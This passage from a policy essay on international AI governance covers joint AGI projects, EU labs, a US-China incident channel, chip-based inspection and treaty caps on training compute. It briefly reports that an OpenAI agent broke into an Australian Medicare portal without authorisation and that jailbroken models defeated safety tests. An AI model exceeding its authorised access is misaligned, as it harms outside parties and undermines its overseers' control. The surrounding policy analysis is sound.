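China would have good reason to doubt the promises. It would have to stop its own frontier work at once and then trust a much stronger United States to keep its word. The promise about sovereignty would matter most at that point, when China would be least able to enforce it. Payments could begin before the project had built anything dangerous, which would help a little.

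A global project such as MAGIC would have fewer enemies if the major powers joined. Forethought thinks that a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but less feasible and more vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council.

### A project more powerful than its members

If AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). The project's board would decide what values to give the AGI. The AGI could then help build superintelligence, which might automate most of the economy, create an army and disarm other states. The board could choose to give this power back, but nobody could force it to.

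Forethought thinks that a private company is the least likely developer to become a world government, because its own government starts out much stronger and can take it over. A coalition of states is harder to stop than a single state because it has more military power and fewer rivals, and it could include the whole chip industry. A multinational project may therefore make a world government more likely.

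The main argument for a joint project is that several governments would run it better than one, since the others could oppose any member that became authoritarian. Forethought favours a coalition of democracies over giving every country a vote. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good system, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. This supports limiting the membership, but not giving one democracy most of the votes.

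The voting shares would also stay fixed. If votes depended on population, a member could use advanced AI to create millions of digital citizens and outvote everyone else. The members would have to negotiate permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

This deadline is less reassuring than Intelsat's history suggests. The United States accepted a smaller vote in 1973 partly because other countries were catching up, as everyone had expected. A state that controlled superintelligence might have no serious competitors and little reason to give up its majority. The members would need working kill switches and split keys before then, because they couldn't count on getting them in the later negotiations.

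These dangers depend on very fast progress by a single project. If AI improves gradually and competitors keep up, a joint project would be powerful in the way a large company or military alliance is, and its members could leave and build their own AI.

### Delay and leaks

Joint projects have a reputation for being slow. Intelsat is a fairly encouraging exception. The international agreement came two years after the American law, and the first satellite followed eight months later, though COMSAT had ordered it before the agreement existed. Two years is also a long time in AI, where the lead has changed hands about every seven weeks.

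Moving slowly can be useful if no rival is close behind. Forethought's proposed project would train models three to ten times larger than anyone otherwise would, to get far enough ahead to pause at dangerous moments. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. If the project became too bureaucratic to keep its lead, it would have sped up AI development without gaining the time to pause.

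A project with many members could also leak secrets. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the Soviet Union's most important spy in the Manhattan Project, was a German refugee with British citizenship. Belfield points out that several Americans also spied on the Manhattan Project, and that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with close allies. This is a fair reply for a small group of old allies, but less so for a group that later admits China. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that stopping the technology from spreading would be hard, if not impossible, for a multilateral project, and that this alone could make the idea undesirable.

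Like a single national project, a joint monopoly could reduce innovation, and Forethought is not confident that it would be better than well-regulated companies.

### What existed in late 2026

By December 2026, no joint effort among middle powers was publicly known to be training a frontier model. Middle powers are rich countries, such as Canada, France and Japan, that are far behind the United States and China in AI. The EUROPA consortium had the most direct plan to train one. In June the consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, won a European Commission competition to build an open-source frontier model in all 24 official EU languages, according to Dutch IT Channel's *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject*.

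The closest thing to a CERN for AI is the European Future AI Initiative, which France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched on 2 December. They plan a non-profit laboratory owned by a public consortium that other states could join, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. Companies have pledged €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help. The founders haven't decided who may use the laboratory's models or whether it will publish the weights. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

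The seven states are also considering contributing 100 million hours of chip time a year. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, this would be about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, more than twice Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. The laboratory could therefore train a large model if it got all of those hours on suitable machines and used them for a single run, but it intends to divide them among projects and to study subjects such as models of the physical world.

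Most of the other efforts share computers or money:

- In October Canada joined EuroHPC, the European supercomputing network, which will let its researchers apply to use Germany's JUPITER, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. JUPITER has about 24,000 AI chips, less than a twentieth of the number in SpaceX's Colossus 2.
- The EU invited bids for seven AI "gigafactories" in July, as reported in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).
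- Nineteen EU states designed a joint AI investment project, and 11 of them were due to start the process of getting approval for their subsidies in September, according to Income Magazine's *Comisia Europeană salută elaborarea primului proiect important de interes european comun*.
- Computing centres in countries including Switzerland, Austria, Norway and Australia take turns to answer questions put to Apertus, the Swiss public model, according to the Dhaka Courier.

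Companies are also joining forces across borders. The Canadian developer Cohere is in effect buying Germany's Aleph Alpha, and Canada's government has taken a stake in Cohere. *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) describes the deal as part of a wider effort to offer alternatives to American and Chinese technology. CERN itself is working with Mistral on a model called Flare, but the model will learn from particle collisions instead of text, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*.

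These countries disagree more about how much to attempt than about whether to cooperate. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises them against trying to match the United States or China in every part of AI. The Oxford Martin School, which also published the multinational blueprint, recommends sharing the expensive early stage of training and then concentrating on promising areas that need less compute. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht objects that European plans spend too little, and on research that will produce results too late, and that nobody has worked out how to protect a serious project from American pressure. The European Future AI Initiative is open to both criticisms, because it will fund work too far from market for many investors and one of its founding partners is AMD, an American chip designer whose exports the US government can restrict.

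## International rules, inspection and limits

Governments can also cooperate by keeping separate AI programmes but agreeing to rules for them. These rules could be as light as a promise to telephone after an accident or as heavy as a ban on training models above a certain size. Each rule deals with some failures of separate programmes but not others.

| Measure | Failure it would reduce | What it would leave |
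|---|---|---|
| Crisis channel | Accidents that look like attacks | Racing, and accidents that nobody has noticed |
| Common tests | Repeated work and results that nobody can compare | Secret models, and governments that ignore bad results |
| International inspection | Suspicion about what a rival is building | Undeclared sites, and the question of how to punish cheating |
| Limits on spread | A growing number of racers | The race between the leaders, and everyone else's dependence on them |
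| Cap or halt on training | The race to build ever larger models | Better training methods, and misuse of existing models |

### Crisis channels

If an American company's AI agent broke into the computers of a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and couldn't tell whether anyone had ordered it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

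The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. They set up a hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a weapon. A US-China channel for AI incidents needs more preparation, because most AI accidents happen inside private companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, lists the steps in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Both governments would first have to make their big AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on and probably hire technical staff to do it. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a Chinese health portal instead of an Australian one, and the news had travelled as slowly, the US government might have had nothing to report for nearly twelve weeks.

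The threshold for reporting also matters. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger a notice, and the Medicare breach would meet that threshold. It would not meet the one implied by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

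A notice also proves little by itself, since a government that had ordered an intrusion could call it an accident. The claim would be more convincing if the government stopped the agent at once and handed over a record of what it had done, but that record might reveal what the model can do. The other government might also refuse the call, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart tried to reach him after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

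### Common tests

China is outside the existing network of government AI institutes, but Chinese and American testers could agree on how to run and score a test. Chinese officials who distrusted an American warning about a model could then have the test repeated. If the model were a closed American one, its developer would have to give Chinese testers access, which it would have little reason to do.

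Common standards can also spread through trade, when companies that want to sell in a large market adopt its rules everywhere. Chatham House, a London think tank, finds that this "Brussels effect" hasn't yet happened with the EU's AI rules. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but the code isn't binding. A military programme that sells nothing abroad would have no commercial reason to adopt another market's rules.

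### How inspectors could check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the usual model for AI inspection. States declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors compare it with the records, seal containers and install cameras. The IAEA can't stop a state from building a bomb. If material is missing, its board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which may or may not act.

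An AI inspectorate would count chips, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so their sales records could provide a starting list of who owns how many. Inspectors could visit data centres to check that the chips were there. They could also look at the power supply and the cables, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, while answering customers' questions can be done with smaller groups.

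States would also report large training runs. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check these reports. Chips would occasionally record a snapshot of the weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a log of the training. Inspectors could rerun short stretches of it to see whether the results matched the snapshots.

The difficulty depends on how large a run the rules forbid. Assume again that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁷ operations, the limit in Forethought's draft treaty, would occupy 100,000 chips for about 290 days. If a country had declared 4 million chips, about as many as Chinese buyers acquired in 2025, a secret run of this size would use 2.5 per cent of them. Inspectors who checked 100 of the declared chips at random would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one used in the run (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰).

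A strict limit is much harder to enforce than a loose one. If the limit were 10²⁵ operations, a violator would need only 1,000 chips, or 0.025 per cent of the total, for the same 290 days. A check of 100 chips would have a 2.5 per cent chance of finding one of them, and inspectors would have to check about 12,000 for a 95 per cent chance.

These sums assume that a check always detects secret training, and they cover only declared chips. Iraq passed the IAEA's inspections in the 1980s while secretly working on a nuclear bomb at undeclared sites. Running 100,000 AI chips would take more than 100 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to conceal from satellites or power companies. But 1,000 chips need about one megawatt and would fit in an ordinary industrial building. Foreign sales records would not include smuggled or domestically made chips.

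Inspection is weakest for anything that is only software. Inspectors can't use a chip count to detect a better training method, a model copied onto a drive, or a series of small runs that distil a rival's model. They also can't use it to find out what an army does with a model it already has.

Chatham House argues that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The United States would surely also refuse to open its military models. Counting chips and measuring power use don't require such access, so these checks are the easiest to negotiate. A government could use them to confirm that its rival wasn't attempting an enormous new training run, which would make restraint less risky in the trust dilemma, but not to confirm that the rival's existing models were safe.

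### Limits on spread

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 let five states keep their nuclear weapons. Other members agreed not to acquire any in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate disarmament. The treaty now has about 190 members. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel is believed to have them. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, though many members don't recognise the withdrawal.

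Belfield proposes an equivalent treaty on AI that would control the supply of chips. A state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its domestic rules for frontier AI. This would limit the number of programmes near the frontier, which usually lowers the risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race. But the treaty would do nothing about the race between the United States and China, the two countries best able to build dangerous systems.

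The treaty would also need to offer other countries something in return for accepting limits. According to Chatham House, many developing countries care more about getting AI infrastructure, data and compute than about writing their own rules, so they might accept limits in exchange for a guaranteed supply. But a guarantee from the US government would be hard to trust after June 2026, when it cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's best models without warning. Open-weight models also weaken the incentive, because a country can download them without accepting any limits.

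### Capping training and deciding when to stop

A cap would bind the leaders as well. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes up the difficulty of how such a limit should end. Most proposed limits are meant to be temporary, because a permanent one would give up much of what advanced AI could offer, and governments may refuse to sign if they can't see how the limit would end.

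Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries agree on a maximum amount of compute for training a model and raise it in steps. Some other countries remain outside with a limited ability to build frontier AI. Members can't switch off each other's data centres, so the main penalty for cheating is a loss of reputation. Finke then rates seven ways of deciding when to relax the limit:

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Respect for sovereignty | Precedent |
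|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI incidents have stopped | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| The world is better prepared | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Members set the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

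The condition is accurate if it tracks whether advanced AI has become safe to develop. Finke considers accuracy the most important quality, followed by respect for sovereignty, ease of verification and precedent.

"Better prepared" could mean that a council of experts agrees the danger has fallen, but governments might disagree with the council and resent its power. A technical target, such as a capable model that testers can't trick into giving harmful answers, would leave less to judgement. But Finke describes one system that went through 3,000 hours of testing without anyone breaking through on all ten test questions. Once anyone could try, several people broke through on all ten within five days. Companies with billions of dollars at stake would also work hard to pass the treaty's test, whether or not their models were safe.

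A lack of incidents is also poor evidence that a limit can safely be lifted. Models could be harmless under the limit and dangerous once it was lifted, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents deliberately. I think Finke's rating of "high" for ease of verification is too generous here, since OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal.

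Finke recommends a five-year limit. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A member could leave because of extraordinary events after giving four months' notice. This period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, and is meant to give members time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

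This is a reasonable answer to not knowing what safety will require, but it puts off the hardest question. Finke's own table gives the recommended approach no rating for accuracy, the quality that matters most. The approach also seems to favour whichever member is keenest to resume, since that member could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Because the cap applies to training runs, members could keep building data centres for other uses. A state could install its chips, then give notice and start a huge run four months later.

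A fixed cap would also become less restrictive as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, a model trained at the cap after five years would be as capable as one that would have needed about 180 times as much compute at the start (2⁷·⁵). The cap would probably slow this improvement, because researchers need compute to test new methods. Members who wanted to stop progress would still have to lower the cap regularly, and each reduction would make violations harder to detect.

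Finke cites the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size and guns of warships from 1922, as an example of a treaty with no early exit. Members couldn't end it before the last day of 1936. Japan gave the required two years' notice in 1934, and the naval race resumed. The treaty still provided fourteen years of restraint, which is a long time compared with the pace of AI development.

If governments agreed to halt frontier training, they would not have to decide how much compute was safe, but each would give up more than it would under a compute limit. Every existing model would also stay in use, including those that can already break into computer networks.

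### Why Chatham House expects a crisis first

Chatham House considers binding international coordination difficult or even impossible under current conditions. It expects a lasting system to emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing would clearly be more politically damaging than coordinating.

Its argument begins with the United States and China. The United States has most of the leading companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to restrict them by treaty. China rejects intrusive inspection. Both countries hope that superintelligence will give them an advantage nobody can match, and each fears the other will get it first.

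Other institutions are too weak to fill the gap. The UN usually works by consensus, so its agreements tend to include only what the least willing member will accept, and it can't override a powerful state. The British government gave its AI institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House estimates is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. Regulators mostly rely on developers to report on themselves or grant access voluntarily. Governments also dispute the evidence about what AI can do, which makes it hard to write rules about its risks.

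I find the point about American incentives the least convincing. Domestic regulation can't stop a Chinese company's agent from attacking an American hospital, and it may slow American developers while their Chinese rivals carry on. A government that wants to regulate therefore has good reason to seek the same rules abroad. The points about inspection and weak institutions are stronger, and the agreements of late 2026 did little to address either problem.

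### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of it. Days later, President Trump and President Xi met in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces nearly identical statements in which their governments announced a communication channel for incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Neither quoted passage defines an incident or specifies who will answer on the channel.

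Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi was more measured and called for AI to remain under human control.

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release at the next talks (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said on television the next day that the main result was an agreement between the two presidents that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

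VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no military limits, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech news portal volny.centrum.cz. It isn't clear whether an officer would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement, that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

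Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Officials planned a further round of the US-China AI dialogue for the 27th, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Public accounts don't show whether that round produced anything.

The rivalry continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

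These agreements are evidence that the two countries can cooperate on AI to some extent, but weaker evidence that they can do so without a crisis first. They followed the intrusions at Hugging Face and Medicare by a few months at most, and Trump promised guardrails while growing technology outages in the United States were causing him political trouble. None of these events was a catastrophe, so fairly small shocks seem able to produce promises to talk, but inspections or a cap may require a much bigger one. Chan calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

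### The UN and China's proposed organisation

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarise the evidence about AI's risks and benefits without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, with its first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026.

The panel could help with the factual disagreement that worries Chatham House. If experts from many countries judged that current safeguards were failing, a government would find it harder to dismiss the warning as American or Chinese propaganda. But the panel can't enter a laboratory or demand a company's test results, so it knows only what developers and governments choose to share. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, when 117 countries voted in favour.

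In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised common rules and wider access to AI, especially for developing countries. This would meet a real need, and China can contribute its open-weight models. However, the proposal included no inspectors and no limits on China's own developers. If the United States stayed out, the organisation could become a bloc for sharing Chinese technology, though a more open one than most. That outcome seems likely as long as Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation".

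### From the Baruch Plan to the nuclear treaties

The first attempt to control the atomic bomb was much more ambitious than anything that later succeeded. Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the UN in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. The plan's designers thought inspection alone would fail, because the same materials and factories can serve both power stations and bombs. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

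The plan failed largely over the order of events. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while America still had a monopoly. Moscow wanted to ban and destroy the weapons before settling the controls, and neither side would go first. Soviet leaders also didn't want to lose their veto or abandon their own bomb project. Aschenbrenner's proposal for a deal on AI, which the United States would offer once it was clearly winning, would put China in much the same position as the Soviet Union.

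Several things had changed by the time the main treaties were signed. Both superpowers had large arsenals, so accepting a limit no longer meant accepting permanent inferiority. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened their leaders, and President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of it ending in nuclear war at one in three or higher. The negotiators also asked for less. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from outside its territory. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections.

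Later treaties extended the limits as verification improved. Satellites could count missile silos, which made the 1972 agreements possible. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) had detailed rules for on-site inspection. In contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated, had no inspectors.

The success was only partial. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, has expired. None of the eight agreements that Finke surveyed defines when its goal would be met. Instead, they mostly regulate how a dissatisfied member can leave. But the NPT still limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and North Korea is the only state that has used its withdrawal clause.

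The most useful lesson for AI is to begin with limits that each side can check without trusting the other. Very large training runs are the closest equivalent to atmospheric nuclear tests, because they need so many chips and so much power that they are hard to hide. This favours starting with a high cap on the size of training runs rather than a strict one.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in ways that would make it harder to inspect. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes large factories to produce, whereas anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them in hours. The amount of nuclear material needed for a simple bomb has stayed roughly the same for decades, but the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, so inspectors would have to keep revising what they were looking for.

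Nuclear weapons had no large civilian market, so governments could ban their sale without damaging the economy. Private companies own most of the chips that train frontier models, and those chips also run search engines and hospital software. A government that agreed to strict limits would have to impose them on some of its richest firms.

Mutual deterrence also made nuclear limits easier to accept, because a side that cheated by building a few dozen extra missiles would still face retaliation. A government that expected a short lead in AI to overturn deterrence would want much better inspection than any nuclear treaty has provided.
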